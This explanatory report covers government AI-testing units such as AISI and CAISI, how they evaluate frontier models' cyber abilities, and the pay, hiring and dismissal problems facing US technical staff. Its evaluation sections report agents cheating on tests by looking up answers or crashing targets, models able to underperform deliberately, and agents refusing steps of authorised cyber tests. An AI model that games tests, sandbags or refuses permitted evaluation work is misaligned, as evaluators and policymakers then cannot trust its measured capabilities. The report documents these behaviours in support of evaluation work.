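# Government capacity to test advanced AI systems, and the loss of technical staff to political turnover

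## What does a government need in order to test an advanced AI system?

Since 2023 several governments have set up small technical units that test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a chemical or biological weapon. Scientists and engineers do the testing, and private companies build nearly all of the systems. The British unit is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American unit is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards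 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The European Union has the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and may evaluate such models itself.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The simplest kind is a list of questions with a marking scheme. For harder ones, engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. They then give it a task. Other kinds need more people. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes sessions in which domain experts probe a model by hand, and trials that compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

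Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it, when a bad result can still change the safeguards or the release date.

Developers already test their own models and publish much of what they find. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its report on the model has chapters on weapons, autonomous work and hacking. One reason for a government to repeat this work is that the developer has an interest in the results, and outsiders may suspect it of bias in either direction. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, but sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. Epoch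 AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* tries to settle the dispute from the public evidence. A government that isn't selling the model can add to that evidence by running its own tests.

AISI also argues that a government needs its own understanding of the technology to respond in time, and that a state body can use national-security information to design its tests. AISI has an interest in justifying its own existence, but the last point is hard to dispute, because a company cannot design a test using intelligence that the state withholds from it. AISI thinks the science is too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

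### One evaluation, from access to publication

AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack is a good example to follow because *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the task, the number of attempts, the amount of computing allowed and the result.

AISI first had to get access to the model. It could not sign up like any other customer because Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The company supplied a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its development. Such access depends on goodwill and agreement. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* refers to a shared objective under which the leading companies work with governments on testing their next models. Someone has to settle how long the testers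 keep the model, what they may do with it, who sees the results first and how the testers will protect the model from theft. That takes lawyers, security officers and researchers whom the developer's own researchers take seriously.

AISI had to prepare its tests before it received a model. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about his work at the institute, Ghanem (2025) explained that testers often have only a short window with an unreleased model, so AISI turned early on to tasks that a computer can mark. These are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player gets past a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of characters, and the computer checks whether the string is correct. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each challenge tests a skill in isolation,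 while a real attack combines many skills.

AISI built a cyber range, a practice network of simulated machines, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Designing a range takes security specialists who know how real company networks fit together and infrastructure engineers who can reproduce them. Ghanem listed what ordinary challenges lack: multiple operating systems, barriers between parts of the network, clues in one place that only make sense in another, false trails, and monitoring that might catch the intruder. Most existing ranges were meant for training people or suited an older generation of AI. Ghanem suspected that few good ranges exist because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

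For the next step, elicitation, AISI told the model explicitly what to do, gave it access to the network and let each attempt run to 100 million tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and testers count them to measure computing effort.) The machine-learning engineer works on the prompts and the scaffold. For example, a long attempt produces more text than a model can hold at once, so in the related experiments of AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, staff used a compaction tool that kept more of the history available to the model. If such a tool drops something the model needs later, the attempt fails for a reason that has little to do with the model's skill.

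AISI ran ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed every step in three of them, becoming the first model to do so. Over all ten it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. Repetition matters because, if the true success rate is 30 per cent, a tester who makes only three attempts has about one chance in three of seeing no success at all. Ten attempts still leave a wide margin of error, with three successes giving a standard 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 60 per cent. Shah reported that a newer checkpoint finished the same range in six of ten attempts a month later, but with samples this small, chance could account for a good part of the difference. This stage needs software engineers who can keep very long sessions running, and someone who knows enough statistics to judge what can be concluded from ten attempts.

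Every attempt leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did. Somebody has to read it, or have software read it and then check the software's work. A failure may mean that the model lacked the skill, or that it refused, gave up or ran into a bug. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's own misuse detector in 30 per cent. Successes can also mislead. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the American center, searched its old transcripts and found agents that had looked up the answers online, or had crashed the target when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On one internal benchmark, at least 4.8 per cent of the transcripts contained a success of that kind. A reader who does not know how a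 task should be solved will not notice such cheating, so this work also requires subject specialists.

AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's three completions in ten attempts that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access. It did not claim more, because its range had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Ghanem had said fourteen months earlier that evading detection was probably the first thing he would want to check, which suggests how long such tests take to build. The model did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site, but AISI recognised that this showed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The newer checkpoint's results the following month supported that caution,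 as it finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Judgements like these require security specialists who will not overstate a result to get attention.

AISI published the results on its website by 22 April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, along with the token budget, the weaknesses of the range and some advice on basic defences. Whoever writes such a report must be precise enough for other researchers to assess the results without including anything useful to an attacker.

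### What the testing unit has to have

The case shows the need for machine-learning engineers and cyber specialists, but biological testing also requires specialists in biology. Testers cannot safely run an experiment to see whether a model would help cause a mass-casualty outbreak, so they use proxies, and domain experts help AISI check that the proxies track the real danger. Experts also write the marking schemes for open-ended questions, and AISI calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts.

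Computing power for testing is surprisingly cheap, up to a point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper, uses 71 of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, with ten models making five attempts at each. With a cap of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, all 3,550 attempts would cost about $35,000, a small sum for a ministry. But success on these tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent, so each further gain of the same size requires doubling the token budget again. The hardest tasks also keep getting longer.

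A testing unit needs secure premises and staff with security clearance because it holds secrets. These include unreleased models, which are attractive to thieves, and private test tasks, which lose their value if they leak into the text on which developers train the next model. According to AISI, detailed work on how an AI system could lead to harm also often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. Only cleared staff can see the most sensitive of this information, and they need a secure place to work on it.

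A government also needs developers' trust, which is harder to buy. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, but it keeps that access only as long as companies believe it will protect their secrets and report fairly on their models. A company that loses that trust can allow less time for testing, provide an older checkpoint, or refuse access altogether.

A testing unit can have all of this and still lack the authority to publish its results. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, describes an order that moved the American center's results into a classified process. The article is a secondhand, strongly opinionated account from a minor outlet, so its details may be unreliable. Still, publication matters. Results kept inside government can guide ministers and generals,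 but they can't help a hospital decide how quickly to patch its systems, and outside researchers can't check them for mistakes.

A headcount, such as AISI's "over 100 technical staff", is a poor guide to what a testing unit can do. Ten more engineers cannot replace a missing virologist, and no number of people can test a model that the developer will not hand over. The staff also need to be in place before the model arrives, because testing schedules leave no time to recruit. In the scheme AISI described in 2024, a quick automated check takes one or two weeks including the report, a standard one adds manual work over another week or two, and the deepest takes several weeks.

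Tests also become too easy as models improve. In 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which would take a person up to 12 hours, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their ability. At that pace, a unit that kept all its staff but stopped building tasks would have almost no way to measure those limits within a year or so. How hard a task the unit could set this month, with what computing budget, and on which company's unreleased model would therefore be more informative than staff retention.

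### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safer

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With the same staff, range and model, AISI would therefore have recorded no completions in April 2026 if it had stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens.

The way McFadyen and colleagues define their scores makes the reason plain. For each attempt *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the attempt ever succeeds and 0 if it does not, and let *κ<sub>i</sub>* be the number of tokens it has used when it first succeeds. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

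*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) · Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* · **1**(*κ<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *t*),

where **1**(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of the *N* attempts that had succeeded by the time they had spent *t* tokens. As *t* grows this number can rise or stay level, but it cannot fall. A score at a small budget is therefore a floor under the model's ability, and an official who takes it for the ceiling will think the model safer than it is.

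The token budget can greatly affect a model's measured ability. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best recent models, that length was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A tight budget lowers results most on the hardest tasks, because the tokens needed rise almost in proportion to the time a person would need. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones did, so a tester who holds the budget fixed to keep results comparable will understate the latest models most, and will also understate the speed of progress. Over the past year's models, AISI's trend line was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

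More computing does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 16,000 to 10 million, and scores rose by 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that testers already run with high limits, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 percentage points. But on a small sample of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added almost 12 points on average. According to AISI, more computing helps when the agent can check its own work, as it can when it writes code or attacks a network. Such tasks include much of what governments worry about.

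A government needs more than a budget to test an advanced AI system. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and scaffolds improved a model about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have, so a low score may reflect a poor test setup. AISI has also found that some models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, which can make a low score misleading too.

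Testers can also overestimate a system's capabilities if they tune a scaffold on the same tasks they later score. AISI guards against this with the standard remedy of keeping the two sets of tasks separate. Underestimation is harder to rule out, because nobody has a way to prove that elicitation has gone far enough. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a determined attacker could.

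### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of the difference between strong and weak elicitation comes from tacit knowledge, which is not written down and leaves with the person who has it. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and admits that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. An engineer who has spent months getting one family of models through long tasks knows things about prompts, tools and typical failures that a successor would have to rediscover.

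*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how experience can help in testing. The paper was written by researchers from AISI, CAISI and several outside groups, including the non-profit evaluator METR. A model did worse on a set of cyber tasks than the team had expected, so they read some transcripts and found that it had been declining key steps as too dangerous. They then wrote a program to search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". It caught a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in varied language and different generations refuse differently. The team found the refusals because they doubted the low score. A newcomer with the same software and instructions might have accepted it and underestimated what the model could do.

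Even the settings of a well-known test can be unwritten knowledge. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, with internet access, while other testers ran it without, so their scores were not comparable. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which was correct. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff discovered the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. Knowing what to test can also be unwritten knowledge. Ghanem argues for leaving testers some slack to experiment with each new model, because a specialist will think of things to try that nobody could list beforehand and that no good automatic test covers yet.

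The agencies know about the problem and have been recording what their staff learn. AISI released Inspect, its testing software, to the public in May 2024 and published an Engineering Playbook of methods and practices in June 2026. Its elicitation protocol asks researchers to record what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues do not repeat dead ends. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the American center contributed lessons to the paper by Dubois and colleagues, who note that most knowledge of the subject is still in blog posts and internal reports. These efforts make some of this knowledge available to new recruits. For what AISI calls the "more intuitive or creative aspects" of elicitation, however, it has a working group and a set of evolving norms, both of which depend on current staff.

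## Why is it hard for public agencies to hire people who can do this work?

A government that loses an experienced tester has to compete for a replacement with the companies whose models it tests. Those companies pay more and can hire foreigners. Governments can offer work with a public purpose and access to unreleased models. The US government has at times recruited well despite the lower pay, but it has had more trouble keeping the people it recruited.

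### What the laboratories pay and what the government can pay

The General Schedule sets the pay of most American civil servants in professional and office jobs. It has 15 grades of ten steps each, plus a supplement that varies by location. By law, salary and supplement together cannot exceed the pay of officials at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior appointees. That pay is $197,200, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Staff can reach the cap even outside the most expensive cities. For the Dallas area, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) lists $197,200 for each of the top three steps of grade 15.

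NIST has a more flexible pay system, with five broad bands instead of the 15 grades, but the maximum salary is the same. In NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), band IV for scientists and engineers in Washington starts at $121,785 and band V ends at $197,200, even for supervisors. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a February 2026 posting for a job testing frontier models at CAISI, lists a salary range of $121,785 to $197,200.

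Congress has given NIST one way to pay above the ceiling. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code lets it appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals at up to the Vice President's salary. But that maximum is less than the bottom of the range for a comparable job at Anthropic, all of NIST shares the 15 positions, and the authority expires in August 2027.

The laboratory job closest to a government tester's is probably the one in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* (2026), on a small team that works out what advanced AI systems can do and builds defences against them. Anthropic offered $320,000 to $850,000 a year for that job, and $350,000 to $850,000 for the one in *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026), on a team that builds evaluations of office work. At the start of 2026 it offered $315,000 to $340,000, plus stock, for research on alignment, the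 problem of making models behave as their developers intend. By the end of June, the salary in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) was $350,000. The bottom of that range had risen by 11 per cent in about half a year, while the federal pay rise that January was 1 per cent.

| Post | Annual salary | Salary over two years |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Frontier Assessment | $121,785 to $197,200 | $243,570 to $394,400 |
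| Anthropic, Alignment (June 2026) | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | $320,000 to $850,000 | $640,000 to $1,700,000 |
| Anthropic, Knowledge Foundations | $350,000 to $850,000 | $700,000 to $1,700,000 |

Anthropic pays such people more than most employers do. The job board that carried the alignment post in June reported a median of $300,000 across 89 disclosed research-engineer salaries, which is still about 50% above the federal pay ceiling.

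Stock widens the gap further. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 at $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that it spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people in its latest quarter, of which about $1.1 billion was stock. Averages from these accounting figures cover all staff, and a few early employees with large holdings can pull them far above what a new engineer receives. The same is true of the $44 million per employee in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), which divides the value of all outstanding options and share awards by the headcount. The average exercise price of the options was $2.91 against an offer price of $83, so many of them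 probably date from when the company was small.

An engineer who spends two years at CAISI on the maximum salary earns $305,600 less in salary than in the alignment post at Anthropic. Anthropic does not publish what stock it grants to individual recruits, so any figure for it is an assumption. If the stock is worth as much as the salary, a lower ratio than the company's average, another $700,000 vests over the two years and the gap reaches about $1 million. With stock at OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, the gap would be about $3.3 million. These sums leave out taxes and the federal pension, and they value the stock at its price on the day of the grant. Anthropic bought back shares from staff and other holders at $25.91 in April 2026, and the price had more than tripled by the time of the listing that autumn. It could equally have fallen, but an engineer who took the government post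 in April gave up the chance of that gain.

Someone who already works at a laboratory can forfeit unvested shares by leaving for government. Most of Anthropic's share awards vest over four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). If such an award vests evenly, an employee who leaves after two years forfeits about half of it.

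There is little political dispute about this. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes federal pay as a fraction of what industry offers "even to median AI talent". It puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, which is close to a cabinet secretary's salary and more than an ordinary tester can earn.

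### Obstacles other than pay

Federal hiring typically takes months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). A standard evaluation can therefore end before an agency fills a vacancy. For one CAISI post, NIST accepted applications from 4 to 29 December 2025 and could begin checking qualifications, choosing a candidate and arranging a drug test only after applications closed.

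Recruits who will work with classified information also need a security clearance, which requires investigators to check their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. The Institute for Law & AI found that the government had no mechanism for clearing outside experts quickly enough in a crisis. Delays also matter in ordinary times if appointments are short, because someone who spends the first six months of a two-year appointment waiting for a clearance can do classified work for only 18 months.

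Citizenship rules shrink the pool of applicants. NIST's notice for the December vacancy, *Apply on USAJobs*, limited the job to American citizens. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas in its posting for the Frontier Red Team. A foreign researcher who has spent years at an American university or laboratory can therefore help Anthropic test its models but cannot take the equivalent job at CAISI.

Limited computing resources also make hiring harder, because researchers' results depend on how much computing they can use. CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the federal salary ceiling, that would pay for about 50 people a year, with nothing left for tests. Anthropic spends almost twice that annual amount on personnel every day. CAISI can still afford a lot of testing,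 because the computing for most tests is cheap. But a researcher who wants to train large models, or to repeat the longest tasks many times, will probably find more opportunity at a company.

### Hiring people who have worked at a laboratory

Many of the people best able to test frontier AI models have worked at a company that develops them, because few other places let an engineer spend months with a model before its release. They know how developers elicit a model's abilities and where a company's own tests are weak. They may also own shares in their former employer, have friends there and hope to return.

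Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from working on matters that would directly affect their own financial interests. Unless the holding is very small, a new tester with Anthropic shares must therefore sell them, stay out of evaluations of Anthropic's models (known as recusal) or obtain a waiver. NIST requires CAISI's testers to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. The America First Policy Institute lists the requirement to sell shares as one of the barriers to recruitment.

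Selling shares can be difficult even for someone who is willing. Before a company lists on the stock market, its employees can usually sell only when it arranges a sale, as Anthropic did in April 2026. After a listing, they often have to wait. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) describes staged limits that would let many current and former employees sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and a further 35 per cent after the company's annual results. A former employee with $2 million in shares who joined CAISI the week after the listing could sell $200,000 of them at once and another $700,000 some months later, if the price did not change. The remaining $1.1 million would still create a conflict of interest. The government can defer the tax on a sale that it requires, but it does not compensate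 the seller if the price later rises.

Testers who recuse themselves can keep their shares, but the agency then loses the use of their expertise. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a tester who cannot work on one company's systems misses a large part of the unit's work, and it is the part they know best. Even if employees sell all their shares, separate ethics rules normally keep them out of matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave it, unless the agency gives permission. That year is half the appointment for someone who comes straight from a laboratory to a two-year post.

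The law also covers an employee who is negotiating for a job with a company, but does little about one who only hopes for an offer. A tester who expects to return to industry in two years has a reason not to embarrass likely employers. Testers who used to work for a company may also be suspected of holding a grudge against it or favouring it over its rivals.

The American center took the risk of hiring someone with industry ties early on. In April 2024 it made five leadership appointments, reported in FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit research group, which put some distance between him and the company. The other four came from universities and elsewhere in government. Two years later, the administration fired a new CAISI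 director within days over his past employment. An agency could avoid such disputes by hiring only people with no connection to the companies, but it would then have to teach them much of what engineers at AI labs already know.

### The routes into federal service

American agencies have several ways to get around the ordinary hiring process, most of which give the recruit less security than a permanent civil service job.

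CAISI used direct-hire authority for its testing post. In ordinary federal hiring, specialists rate and rank the applicants, and military veterans receive preference. Direct-hire authority lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip those steps and appoint any qualified applicant. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported in 2019 that NIST had extended this authority to senior scientific and engineering posts. Direct hire makes choosing a candidate faster, but recruits must still pass the later checks.

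The same post was a term appointment, which has an end date, and NIST could extend it to up to four years without a new competition. NIST could also require a one-year trial period. At the end of the trial, the employee automatically loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping him or her advances the public interest. NIST attached the same conditions to a CAISI research scientist's post.

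Other jobs belong to the excepted service, which lies outside the competitive system and lets agencies use their own hiring procedures. Some of these jobs are permanent, but employees may wait up to two years for protection against dismissal. Congress has also created special hiring authorities for scientists that offer even less job security. Under the U.S. Code, the Energy Department can appoint people for up to three years, and a senior official can dismiss them at any time for poor performance or because research needs have changed.

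An agency can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university, a state government or a qualifying non-profit can lend it an employee for up to two years, extendable to four. The two organisations agree on how to share the cost, so the person can keep a salary above the federal cap. The person also has a job to go back to, and either side can end the loan early. Companies, including the AI laboratories, cannot lend staff this way. The Institute for Law & AI wants Congress to reform the Act or create a new authority for private-sector experts.

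Special government employees are part-time or temporary advisers who serve no more than 130 days in a year, can keep an outside job, and have virtually no tenure. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists pay of about $484 to $630 a day for outside experts at the level of grade 15, or at most $82,000 for 130 days. NIST can pay more to match a private salary if it documents the justification. The conflict-of-interest statute still applies, so an adviser who is still paid by a laboratory cannot help test its models.

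Fellowships usually last a year or two, and a university or foundation pays some fellows. ExecutiveGov reported in December 2025 that CAISI was seeking guest researchers and partnerships with non-profits, as well as employees, to help with 17 tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan. NIST also brings in researchers through universities that hold awards under its Professional Research Experience Program. George Washington University advertised one such post, in the use of AI for cybersecurity (*PREP Research Associate*, 2026). These researchers can do much of the technical work, but they don't have a civil servant's protections, and their posts depend on the collaboration continuing.

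Finally, an agency can hire a contracting firm. The firm sets its own staff's pay, so it can match the market, but the agency also has to cover the firm's overheads and profit. The work ends when the contract does, and what the staff have learned stays with the firm. Officials must still make the decisions reserved for government, so the agency needs someone of its own who can judge the firm's results.

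### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set up the AI and Tech Talent Task Force to recruit technical staff across the federal government. The task force published its results six months later in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Nextgov's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024) reports that agencies had by then filled more than 150 posts and planned to fill over 500 more in fiscal 2025. Those figures cover "AI and AI-enabling" roles, a category much wider than model testing, so they do not show how many people could have done CAISI's work.

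Still, the drive brought in experts at federal salaries. Bennett wrote in *Time* in April 2025 that more than 200 experts had left the private sector for government. Angelica Quirarte, one of the recruiters, said she had helped hire about 250.

Quirarte estimated that only about 10 per cent of her 250 recruits, or some 25 people, remained, according to The Independent's account of the *Time* report. This is one recruiter's recollection from the spring of 2025, not an official count, and it does not distinguish between people who were dismissed and people who left. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, gives a plausible reason for the scale of the loss. Many of the recent hires were still probationary employees, whom agencies could dismiss easily, when the new administration began cutting the workforce in February 2025. *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules and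 Reduced Staff Levels* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, confirms that many agencies then reduced their probationary and trial staff.

The cuts also made the next round of hiring harder. Quirarte expected the administration to find it "really hard" to hire more technologists. Jacqueline Simon, policy director of the largest federal employees' union, told the Miami Herald that people who came back would start again as probationary employees without rights, which she called "not an attractive prospect". Neither is a neutral observer, but their argument doesn't depend on their opinions of the administration, because engineers considering a federal job can see what happened to recent hires.

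At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, put that argument to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking how the government could recruit technologists for its new US Tech Force programme after firing so many. Kratsios called the firings and the recruitment "separate issues" (Government Executive, 2026). Even if the decisions were separate, a candidate has good reason to consider the firings when deciding whether to join.

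### Can the mission make up for lower pay?

Kratsios returned to the subject before the House science committee on 22 July 2026. His written testimony, *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (Kratsios, 2026), covered research policy in general, but a member asked him whether CAISI had enough resources. According to FedScoop, he answered that the center could "certainly benefit from more". He said that government recruitment was difficult, and harder still for experts in testing and evaluation, who could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service between other jobs.

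Short posts make service cheaper for the recruit. The engineer in the earlier example gives up about $500,000 a year, so a two-year tour costs $1 million and a ten-year career about $5 million. Recruits who never meant to stay also have less use for lifelong tenure. The rise in AI share prices may help, because it has made some engineers rich enough to ignore salary, though they also have the most shares to sell. In return for lower pay, testers see several companies' unreleased models, which no laboratory can offer, and their results may influence national policy. AISI already advertises this early access to recruits.

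The 2024 results support part of this case. More than 200 people accepted federal jobs even though laboratories were already paying more, and Christiano's appointment shows that the American center could attract a leading specialist. Pay was a serious obstacle but did not stop recruitment. However, the hiring drive could not promise recruits that they would be able to finish their tours. An engineer willing to lose $1 million for two years of useful work may refuse a post that could end after six months if it meant the same loss.

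CAISI's recruitment is harder to judge. NIST's statement that it has a "severe shortage of candidates" is the legal condition for using direct-hire authority, and it does not show how many people applied or turned down an offer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes CAISI, renamed CAISSI by November 2026, as a "tiny" division that had lost staff and had no permanent leader. Those facts suggest that the mission was not enough to keep staff, but they do not show how much of the loss was due to pay and how much to the turmoil in its leadership.

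Scientists are also attracted by the chance to publish. CAISI's research scientist posting listed writing research papers and publicizing the findings among the duties, but by November the center had stopped publishing its research. A scientist who took that job would have accepted lower pay and then lost the chance to build a public record of results, which matters a great deal to someone who expects to need another job in two years.

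## How can technical civil servants be removed?

The type of appointment and the date of hire mostly determine how easily the government can remove an engineer from a two-year post at the American testing center before it ends. Two people running the same tests can therefore have very different protection from removal.

Permanent staff who have finished their probation have the most protection against removal. Chapters 43 and 75 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code deal with poor performance and misconduct. They generally require an agency to give these employees 30 days' written notice with reasons, and to consider any reply before deciding. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which Congress set up to review personnel decisions from outside the agency that made them. There are five main ways around some or all of this process.

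| Route | Whom it reaches | Notice and appeal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal in probation | Staff in the first year or two of a post | No fixed notice; appeal only on narrow grounds | Available; appeals over the 2025 mass dismissals continue |
| End of a term | Staff on fixed-term appointments | The end date serves as notice; no appeal against non-renewal | Available |
| Pressure to resign | Almost anyone | A resignation counts as voluntary unless the employee proves coercion | Available |
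| Reduction in force | Anyone whose post the agency abolishes | Normally 60 days; staff can contest the procedure | Available, with new limits during shutdowns |
| Schedule Policy/Career | About 8,000 people in listed posts | No statutory notice; no appeal to the Board | In force since June 2026; lawsuits undecided |

### Probation and the mass dismissals of 2025

An agency can dismiss a probationary employee with a short letter that takes effect the same day. Probationary employees can include recently promoted staff as well as new recruits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). An experienced government scientist may therefore be at risk after a promotion.

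New units are especially vulnerable to the dismissal of staff in probation. An order to dismiss all such staff would remove half of a testing unit with 15 people in probation out of 30, but only 1 in 20 staff at an established laboratory with 30 in probation out of 600. For an organisation that hires steadily, the share of staff at risk is roughly the share it hires each year multiplied by the length of probation in years. Extending probation from one year to two would therefore double the laboratory's share to 1 in 10.

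The unit could also lose a whole specialism. Suppose each organisation has three virologists and recent hires are spread at random among the staff. The chance that all three are on probation is about 1 in 9 at the unit and about 1 in 8,800 at the laboratory.

In 2025 the new administration ordered dismissals of this kind across the government. On 20 January the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, told agencies to list all their probationary employees. It later set a deadline of 13 February for dismissing those who were not "mission-critical", then extended it to 17 February. OPM also supplied a dismissal letter that gave every recipient the same reason, poor performance. Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*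 (2025). NIST was among the agencies that prepared dismissals.

Agencies could ask OPM for exemptions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had 435 employees, 20 of them probationary, which is close to the imaginary laboratory's 1 in 20. Its chair told OPM in January that she had decided to keep all 20. Twelve days later she wrote again, explaining that 13 of them were working on the recent air collision in Washington, four on a crash in Philadelphia and two on a collapsed bridge in Baltimore. An OPM adviser then agreed to exempt them. The imaginary testing unit would have had to make such a case for half its staff, and its work is much harder to explain to an outsider than a plane crash investigation.

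Unions, private organisations and the State of Washington sued over the dismissals. On 13 March 2025 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ordered agencies to offer thousands of people their jobs back, and called the claim that they were dismissed for poor performance "a lie", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The Supreme Court suspended his order. In his final ruling that September, Alsup found that OPM had directed other agencies to dismiss their staff without the authority to do so and under a false pretence, but he did not reinstate anyone. Daily Journal's *Alsup concedes defeat to Trump in employee firings case* (2025) reports that the workers' only relief was "corrective letters" stating that they did not lose their jobs over performance.

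Even that result is not final, because in August 2026 the government asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to reverse it. *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that government lawyers argued that OPM had acted within its powers, that Alsup had no jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck".

Even if the ruling survives, it will give a tester at NIST limited protection. Much of Alsup's objection was that OPM had made decisions that belonged to each agency. A Commerce Secretary who independently decided to dismiss NIST's probationary staff would avoid that objection, but would still need to give an honest reason.

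Dismissed staff from the Interior Department and the Department of Homeland Security have argued instead that an agency that removes hundreds of people at once is carrying out a reduction in force and must follow the rules for one. The Merit Systems Protection Board disagreed and held that it had no jurisdiction. The staff have appealed to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions, as Doubleday (2026) reported in *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*.

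### Expiring terms and pressure to resign

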